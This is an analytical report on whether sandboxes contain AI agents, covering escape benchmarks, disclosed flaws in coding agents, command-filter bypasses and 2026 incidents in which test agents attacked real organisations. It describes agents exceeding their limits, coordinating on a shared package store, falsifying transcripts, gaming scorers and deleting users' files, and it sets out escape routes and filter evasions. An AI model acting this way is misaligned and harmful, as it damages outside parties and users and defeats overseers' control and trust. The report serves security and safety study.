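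Every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench belongs to a documented class with a known method of attack, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can discover a new flaw. AISI reports that every successful escape in the first results used an already public flaw. The models may have read about some of these flaws during training. AISI keeps a second set of tasks private for its own evaluations.

The benchmark also excludes escapes from hypervisors, leaks through shared hardware and attempts to persuade the human operators. Nobody monitors the agent or tries to stop it, so it has no need to hide what it is doing.

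For these reasons, the results do not show how likely an agent is to escape from an up-to-date, carefully configured container. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers to treat plain Docker as insufficient by default, and they cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as a minimum.

### Virtual machines and shared files

A hypervisor may not be enough either. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in late August 2026, describes a test that included both hypervisors and unknown flaws. An engineer told GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The virtual machine used QEMU, the large traditional monitor.

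The engineer counts three escapes. In the first, the agent attacked a recently disclosed flaw in the host kernel, and the whole computer locked up. SandboxEscapeBench would have scored this as a failure. After the engineer updated the kernel, the agent got out through flaws in a networking library. Developers had already fixed those flaws, but the fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little help and escaped by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

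The conditions favoured the agent in some ways. It started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, whereas an agent that starts inside would have to work out what software surrounds it. The engineer's computer also had some protections against hardware attacks turned off. This is one person's account of one computer, but two complete escapes show that an ordinary virtual machine does not reliably contain such a model.

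The agent did not escape from a Firecracker microVM, though the engineer thinks it might have with more time. It locked up the host again, through kernel flaws that already had fixes. The failure to escape is a good result for a company that wants to keep customers' data apart, but the lockup would also have stopped a control program on the same host.

An agent may not need to escape if the host shares too much with its container. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (November 2026) describes a program that runs coding agents in containers, and records the attacks that defeated seven versions of it. No attack broke through the container's separation from the host or gained extra privileges, but nine serious attacks succeeded through what the host shared with the container. The designs had passed their own escape tests, so those tests were too narrow.

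### Red Hat's test of two sandboxes

If different sandboxes stop different attacks, operators could combine them. Red Hat, which sells a product that uses Kata Containers, published a small test of this in July 2026, using three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in a Kata virtual machine. Another ran in OpenShell, an Nvidia sandbox that shares the host's kernel but restricts what programs can do and blocks network connections to unapproved addresses. The third ran in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

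Red Hat tried two attacks on each:

| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's secrets to another server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use a known kernel flaw to alter data that other containers read | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Kata does not inspect network traffic, so it could not detect the first attack. OpenShell relies on the kernel to enforce most of its restrictions, so it could not stop an attack on the kernel.

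These results were predictable because Red Hat chose one attack that Kata is not designed to stop and one that OpenShell is not designed to stop. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in showing that customers need both. Testing a single kernel flaw gives little evidence of how Kata would handle others. The comparison is still unusual. Rashidi found that none of the survey's five isolation papers and six access-control papers compared the two approaches on the same benchmark.

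Red Hat's engineer ran the attack commands directly, without waiting for the model to choose them. This was a sensible way to test the sandboxes, but it provides no evidence about how often an agent would try either attack.

### Ability and inclination

SandboxEscapeBench and the Trail of Bits test both instructed the model to escape, so they mainly measure ability. An operator also needs to know how often an agent would cross a boundary when nobody has asked it to, since a very capable agent that never tries may be safer than a weaker one that tries constantly. But the operator of a critical system can't rely on an agent's good inclinations alone, because an attacker may take control of the agent through prompt injection.

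Security tests often reveal by accident what models are inclined to do. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations had tried to cheat. Cheating here means using shortcuts that are outside the task's scope or against the rules. The models did not reliably admit to it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

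Anthropic has studied more directly what agents are inclined to do, in experiments published in September 2026. It based them on several real incidents in which agents had acted against outside people or organisations during security tests, including the one in AISI's *Incident Report*. An automated AI auditor simulated the agents' surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

In one scenario, the model had to find a secret in a hacking exercise, but the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. In another scenario, the model had ordinary programming, data or operations work that it could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

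| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. It also names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in a third of its runs in the first scenario but never tried to leave its sandbox in the second. A model's behaviour in one situation is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

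Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. The auditor adapts to each model and tries to provoke it, so a fixed test would probably produce lower figures. Anthropic also does not know how often agents face impossible tasks in real work.

In every run where the models did severe harm, they correctly described their surroundings as fake. In 76% of such runs, Mythos 5 treated the entire environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but assumed that anyone it met there was a bot or an actor. A model might behave better if it thought real people would suffer. However, Mythos 5 had also called its environment a simulation in one of the original incidents, while it was attacking real systems.

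A third scenario separates a model's inclination to attack from its ability more clearly. Anthropic recreated part of an attack on an outside company through a shared service and made the flaws easy to exploit, so a model that did not attack was unlikely to have lacked the skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 presumably had similar skills, so the extra training seems to have changed the model's inclination to attack.

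### Out-of-scope actions on ordinary requests

Agents also overstep their limits on tasks that have an easy, legitimate solution. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests and counted the runs in which an agent changed something, or read something sensitive, without permission. In one example, three of the four agent products asked to tidy up a folder deleted the only copy of a set of working passwords and keys along with the rubbish.

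The 17.1% figure in Rashidi's survey comes from this study's experiment with 76 scenarios, and was measured with the agent Claude Code running a model called GLM-4.6. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, it never overstepped. When Qu and colleagues removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. The survey's account needs two corrections. Rashidi describes the out-of-scope actions as benign, but only the requests were benign. And 17.1% was not the highest rate, because another model reached 21.1% in the same experiment.

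The main benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Its highest rate is 27.7%, for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All these rates may be slightly too high, because a person who rechecked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable. These acceptable runs were all in one type of scenario.

Spelling out the limits helped less in the main benchmark, where the wording and the files also varied: the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Anthropic found a much stronger effect from an outright prohibition. It replayed part of an incident in which Opus 4.7 had found a real company's website during an exercise, and the model took some action against the site in about 69% of the replays. This fell to 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator's instructions forbade it. An operator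 could easily add such an instruction, but only for dangers that someone has anticipated.

The software around the model may matter more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to these pauses.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, complicates this explanation. It found out-of-scope behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 tests with four agent products and five models. The choice of agent product accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations, and the choice of model for 21%. This time, however, the worst combination was OpenHands with GLM-5, at 57.2%, and the best was Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, at 4.8%.

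The follow-up used different models and counted any files that an agent added or deleted without being asked. These differences may explain part of the reversal. The follow-up also directed more runs to the scenarios that most often caused trouble, and added text or files that encouraged the agent to overstep, so the 19.51% does not estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. In both studies, the choice of agent product mattered a great deal, but an operator could not use the studies to choose the safest product.

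A stronger sandbox would have prevented few of these actions. The agent that deleted the passwords had permission to delete files in that folder, and it would have had the same permission in a microVM or on a separate machine.

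## Disclosed flaws in container software and agent sandboxes

Developers and security researchers publish records of the software flaws they find, usually with the affected versions, the possible consequences and a severity score out of 10. Such a record is good evidence that an attacker could have broken an isolation boundary, but it does not show how often anyone did. It often gives the version that fixed the flaw, though the fix protects only computers where it has been installed.

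### Container software and hypervisors

Many agent sandboxes depend on runc, a program that starts containers. In 2024, its developers fixed a flaw that could let a specially made container reach the host's files. Rashidi confirmed the flaw using the US government's vulnerability database and notes that the flaw predates software made for agents. A sandbox that still uses an unpatched version of runc is vulnerable whether it holds an agent or an ordinary program.

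Containers that run AI models often use the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives them access to graphics processors. Researchers demonstrated flaws in the toolkit at Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025 and again in May 2026. The security company Trend Micro runs the contest and pays researchers for new flaws in widely used products. In 2026, two of the three attempts on the toolkit succeeded. To count, an attack had to start inside a container and run code on the host (Childs, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, 2026). Trend Micro notes in *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) that a real attacker would first need some access to the container. An agent running in the container already has that access.

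Another contestant escaped from a virtual machine on VMware ESXi, a commercial hypervisor, and ran code in a second virtual machine on the same host. An operator who keeps an agent and a control program in separate virtual machines on one host relies on this boundary. Amazon Web Services helped fund a $100,000 prize for an escape from Firecracker, but the published results list no attempt on it. The lack of attempts may mean Firecracker is hard to break, though a failed attempt would have been better evidence.

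Researchers are still finding new ways to escape containers. In November 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (2026) published research on container escapes through Docker Model Runner, a tool for running AI models.

### The Claude Cowork demonstration

Researchers at the company Accomplish AI tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can run in a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, they connected a folder to a new session, sent one short message and watched the agent escape. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, a news brief from July 2026, summarises a TechRadar article on the research, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. This was a research demonstration, although the brief's headline suggests an incident. The brief mentions login keys that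 the agent could have stolen, but no actual theft.

"Zero-day" normally means a flaw that developers have had no time to fix. Linux developers had fixed this one in mid-June, more than a month before Accomplish AI announced its findings on July 23.

An administrator inside the virtual machine could already write to the Mac's files. The Linux flaw, rated almost 8 out of 10 for severity, let the agent obtain administrator rights there. It could then read and change anything that the Mac's user could, without any failure in the hypervisor.

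Accomplish AI said that about 500,000 people had been exposed, meaning that they could have been attacked, not that they were. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the case as *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026). An estimate of how often agents escape that relied on counting the monitor's entries would therefore include some research.

Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default. The Next Web describes the issue as addressed, but SC Media UK says people who still run the agent on their own Macs remain exposed. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) describes a separate flaw that let an attacker who could already run code on the Mac tamper with Cowork's virtual machine and keep control of it each time it started. Rapid7 advises users to upgrade Claude Desktop to a version later than 1.2278.0.

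### The agent programs' own checks

A coding agent usually has checks of its own, such as asking whether the user trusts a project before running anything in it. Rashidi confirmed three flaws in coding tools, all of which the developers have fixed:

| Product | Possible consequence | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022 | An attacker's commands could run | 7.8 | 17.14.12 (Visual Studio) |
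| Claude Code | Code from an untrusted project could run before the user agreed to trust it | 8.8 | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code | A malicious project could steal data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user agreed to trust it | 7.5 | 2.0.65 |

In both Claude Code flaws, the program acted on a project's contents too early. A container would have limited what the untrusted code could reach but would not have protected an access key stored inside the container.

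Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents. Contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, while the agent was doing an ordinary job. Persuading the model to say something forbidden did not count unless the attack also crossed a security boundary. The rules also excluded attacks that worked only when the user had switched off the agent's permission checks. The results come from the daily reports that Childs (2026) published as *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*:

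| Product | Attempts | Succeeded with new flaws | Succeeded with known flaws | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three attempts against Claude Code worked, so its zero in the third column does not mean that it resisted attack. One used a flaw that Anthropic already knew about but evidently had not fixed in the version used in the contest. Another used a flaw that overlapped with an earlier attempt.

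The contest shows that skilled people could break all of these products in ordinary use. Ten successes in 11 attempts is not a useful estimate of how easily an attacker could do so, because contestants prepare their attacks in advance and Trend Micro says it had to turn some entrants away because of a record number of submissions.

Trend Micro says the flaws arise mainly because the agents rely on older developer tools that can do far more than the agents need, and because the agents prompt users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Outsiders cannot yet check this diagnosis, because Trend Micro is withholding the details while vendors prepare fixes. The company also sells security products, so it benefits from attention to such flaws.

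The category returned at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 with the same exclusions (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) lists coding tools among the products that contestants exploited. Contestants found 98 new flaws across all categories, which also included phones and printers (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

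### Command filters

Many coding agents use a denylist to block commands that look dangerous and an allowlist to approve commands that look safe, and they ask the user about everything else. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) argues that the denylist matters most, because users approve 93% of the requests they see and probably do not read many of them.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They first worked out what each list was meant to prevent. For example, one list blocked six commands that print files of secret settings, so its purpose was to stop the agent from printing those files. A language model then proposed other commands that might have the same effect, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox to check. The whole test took three hours and cost $25.

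The analysis covered seven kinds of file operation, such as reading, deleting and copying. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it missed at least one command that could perform it. Each percentage is a share of the lists that tried to block that operation, not of all 1,709. The percentages vary by type of file operation, not by class of bypass as stated in Rashidi's survey.

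These figures are probably too low, because the model will have overlooked some commands. The study also left out network operations, such as sending a file to another server. However, Chen and Lin call a list fragile if it has even one gap, and they assume an attacker who knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. A fragile list may still stop an agent that tries the most obvious command by mistake.

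Lengthening the lists is impractical. The average list would need 217 more commands to block file reading completely. Some omissions are deliberate, because a command that can do harm may have many legitimate uses. Even Claude Code's built-in list for its automatic mode, which sends risky commands to a second model for review, lacked a standard program that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin reported this to Anthropic, which was still reviewing the report when they published.

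An allowlist can also fail if it approves commands by name alone. Researchers at Pillar Security found that Codex automatically approved a command that normally only reads information but could do much more with certain options. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in version 0.95.0 and paid the researchers a reward for a high-severity flaw.

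### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

The Codex flaw was one of seven that Pillar published in July 2026. The other six affected Codex, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox.

Code editors make this possible because, when a developer opens a project, they may automatically run programs specified in its settings. An agent that can change those settings can choose what the editor runs, and the editor is outside the sandbox. As with the gateway in the seL4 example, the harm passes through a permitted channel, so a stronger boundary around the agent would not help.

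Another flaw involved Docker's background service, which has broad privileges on the host. Agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach the service from inside their sandboxes and use it to do things they could not do directly.

Pillar lists five of the seven issues as fixed. It records no fix for the other two, which are both in Antigravity. Google accepted them as valid but lowered their rating because it considered them hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Getting a user to trust such a project seems easy, because developers often open other people's projects, and under Pwn2Own's rules a malicious repository is a normal way to attack a coding agent.

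Pillar sells software that monitors how files pass from agents to other programs, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this problem. But Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, which suggests the flaws were real.

### Network filters

An agent that cannot leave its sandbox may still be able to send secrets out of it. Operators often try to prevent this with a filter that allows connections only to approved servers. In October 2026, the security startup AIR announced a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could use a specially made security certificate to send data through an approved server to an unapproved one. The filter did not block this because the sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly. Smalley's account does not suggest that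 the virtual machine around the agent also failed.

AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out.

### Reports of file misuse

Few of the harms that users report appear in vulnerability databases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 agent products. Only 11 of the reports came from the US vulnerability database, and most of the rest were complaints on GitHub, social media or product forums.

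Zhong and colleagues classified 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks and deleted them in 39%, and the remaining 17% involved leaked secrets. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

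Hidden instructions from attackers contributed to only 21 of the 290 reports, while in 130 the model simply did the wrong thing. One agent tried to delete a file with an unusual name and deleted the user's home directory instead. The software around the model contributed to 218 reports, often because a rule that stopped the agent's built-in file tools from reading or deleting a file did not apply to its command line.

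Zhong and colleagues compared six major products and found that OpenCode had no sandbox for commands. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had sandboxes that users needed to turn on. Codex and Cursor turned theirs on by default, but offered to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox. Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as building a program or using a graphics processor, and repeated requests for exceptions encourage users to stop using sandboxes. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

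The review cannot show how often agents misuse files, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a problem. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but these counts may only reflect how many people use each product and how readily they complain. Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that lets users undo an agent's changes, so they had a reason to look for problems it could solve. They report that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known. The true share is probably lower, since people who never notice a leaked password do not report it.

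## Incident reports: AI agents outside their intended boundaries

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In most of the other incidents that came to light that summer, the agents could already reach the internet, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox.

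### How a shared package store undid OpenAI's isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. Each agent had its own container inside a virtual machine, and OpenAI meant to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal store, which ran a program called Artifactory. Nearly every failure in OpenAI's technical report on the incident involves this shared service:

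| Date (2026) | Boundary that failed | Class of weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Between sandboxes | Shared login to a shared service | Agents exchanged messages |
| May 26 | Sandbox to internet | Flaw that made the store fetch outside addresses | Internet access |
| June 26 | Store user to store administrator | Faulty check when renewing a login | Control of the store |
| July 8–9 | Sandbox to internet | Further flaws in the rebuilt store | Internet access again |
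| July 9 | Container to virtual machine | Not given by OpenAI | Control of the virtual machine |
| July 19 | Store's container to its host | Publicly known Linux kernel flaw | Control of the host and connected systems |

In May, during training, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to leave these first messages, because OpenAI had given them all the same login, which let them leave files in the store.

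OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the store failed. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of the agents' messages and instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed late on July 4. The outage led OpenAI to discover that agents had taken control of the store.

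OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. Fixing the known flaws evidently did not make the store a reliable boundary.

On July 9, one agent escaped its container and took control of the virtual machine around it. A second agent independently did the same that night and then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it at first, even though it controlled the machine, but it got past them by exploiting the store, which could make outside connections.

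The events of July 19 came after the attack on Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. Agents escaped from the container that held the store and took control of the host, which is the danger that critics of containers usually worry about. They then took over a cluster of OpenAI's machines, read 956 stored secrets and created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. In a separate run that day, agents regained administrator access to the store with keys that earlier agents had left there. The store therefore connected agents that ran at different times, as well as those that ran at the same time.

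### About 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

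One agent started the board by asking for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had joined, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Another agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but treated helping the group as worthwhile.

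Faulty test questions contributed to this. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI gives a lower figure of 22%, based on the 198 of 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have removed much of the pressure to cheat by checking the questions, without changing the sandbox. But ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, and an operator cannot always identify them in advance.

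The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and were trying to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented one.

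Some agents also learned to falsify their records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, and each case they found was a small and obvious test. They could not rule out subtler cases, so the transcripts are not completely reliable.

### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the internal model or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

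The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found several errors in its work and said they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The investigators' figures for the scale of the attack are probably the most reliable part of their work. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on which examples GPT-5.6 Sol chose.

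They were not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or confirm its technical report. The account of which boundaries failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike and others to help validate its key findings.

### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems with users' passwords and keys that were exposed on the internet, and through flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets) and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

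Customers were much less affected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software was clean. In the later account that Schneier quotes, the company says the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions. The agents' narrow aim probably explains much of this. Their access would have let them do far more harm if their task had called for it.

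Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Because agents can try many routes quickly, they can breach a defence that stops most of their attempts.

### OpenAI's missing safeguards and remedies

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its coding product. In preliminary tests after the incident, the product's instructions and surrounding software cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A reviewing model would also have flagged most of their dangerous actions.

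We therefore cannot use the incident to estimate how often OpenAI's products attack other companies. It is much better evidence about the sandbox, because a sandbox has to work when the other safeguards fail.

OpenAI changed the test environment in three main ways:

- It required every job to run in a microVM, and now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code.
- It put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster.
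- It removed the package store from that environment entirely.

The virtual machines alone would probably not have prevented the attack. Agents first reached the internet on July 8, before any of them is known to have taken over the virtual machine around its container. The network changes and the removal of the store address the agents' route more directly. OpenAI still lets some jobs use a service that supplies web content. In May, agents used a similar service to create repositories on Hugging Face, so its replacement needs the same scrutiny as the store did.

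OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received an alert in June and let the run continue. The extra monitoring may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

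### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and the company later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The isolation Anthropic was relying on was therefore missing, and Claude could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier.

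Claude Opus 4.7 caused what Anthropic initially called the most serious damage. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. It exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords to obtain credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

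Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Claude used credentials from that system to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Here too an agent did harm through a package repository, but this one was public, and the victims trusted its packages.

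In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, again through basic weaknesses. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed the case from different points, the model usually continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

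In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asks outside testers to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation, check that the task is solvable and tell the model explicitly what it may attack.

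Anthropic also reviewed records of its recent internal tests. It found that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, but found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. This finding is encouraging, but its reliability depends on how well the automated review works. When Anthropic tried other new monitors on the original incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

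### AISI's test and the Medicare portal

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a hacking exercise. In July 2026, it found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by these models.

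In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped the harmful actions, because they went through a connection that AISI had allowed.

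Some agents had mistakenly received instructions that made the exercise seem impossible, but others misbehaved even though they could have solved it properly. In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only after the agents had acted. AISI has since tightened its network controls and now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.

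Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an OpenAI agent accessed both public and non-public files on a portal for Australian Medicare statistics. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, says the agent reached four government systems. The portal's public reporting page had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the server without a password. The breach happened on June 18, but OpenAI did not notify the government until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox.

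### Harm within granted permissions

An agent can also cause damage with access that its operator meant it to have. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted important files and databases without their approval, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Presumably, the developers had given the model access to this data. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand.

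This case is weaker evidence than the others because the OECD's summary is machine-written and based on press coverage, but it follows the same pattern as the file losses that Zhong and colleagues reviewed. Backups would have helped, and so would a login that could read the database but not erase it.

The agents could leave messages in OpenAI's package store with the access they had been given, but some had stolen administrator access by the time the store failed on July 4. OpenAI attributes the outage to the volume of the agents' activity. It does not say how much of that activity depended on the stolen access, so we cannot tell whether the agents could have brought the store down using only the access they had been given.

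### What the reports show about frequency

One well-documented escape is enough to disprove a claim that agents cannot get out of a particular kind of sandbox. Estimating how often they get out is much harder, partly because many incidents come to light only when someone searches old records:

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected it that week, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on July 20 |
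| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI found it in old records in mid-August |
| First three Anthropic cases | From April | Anthropic found them in old records on July 24 |
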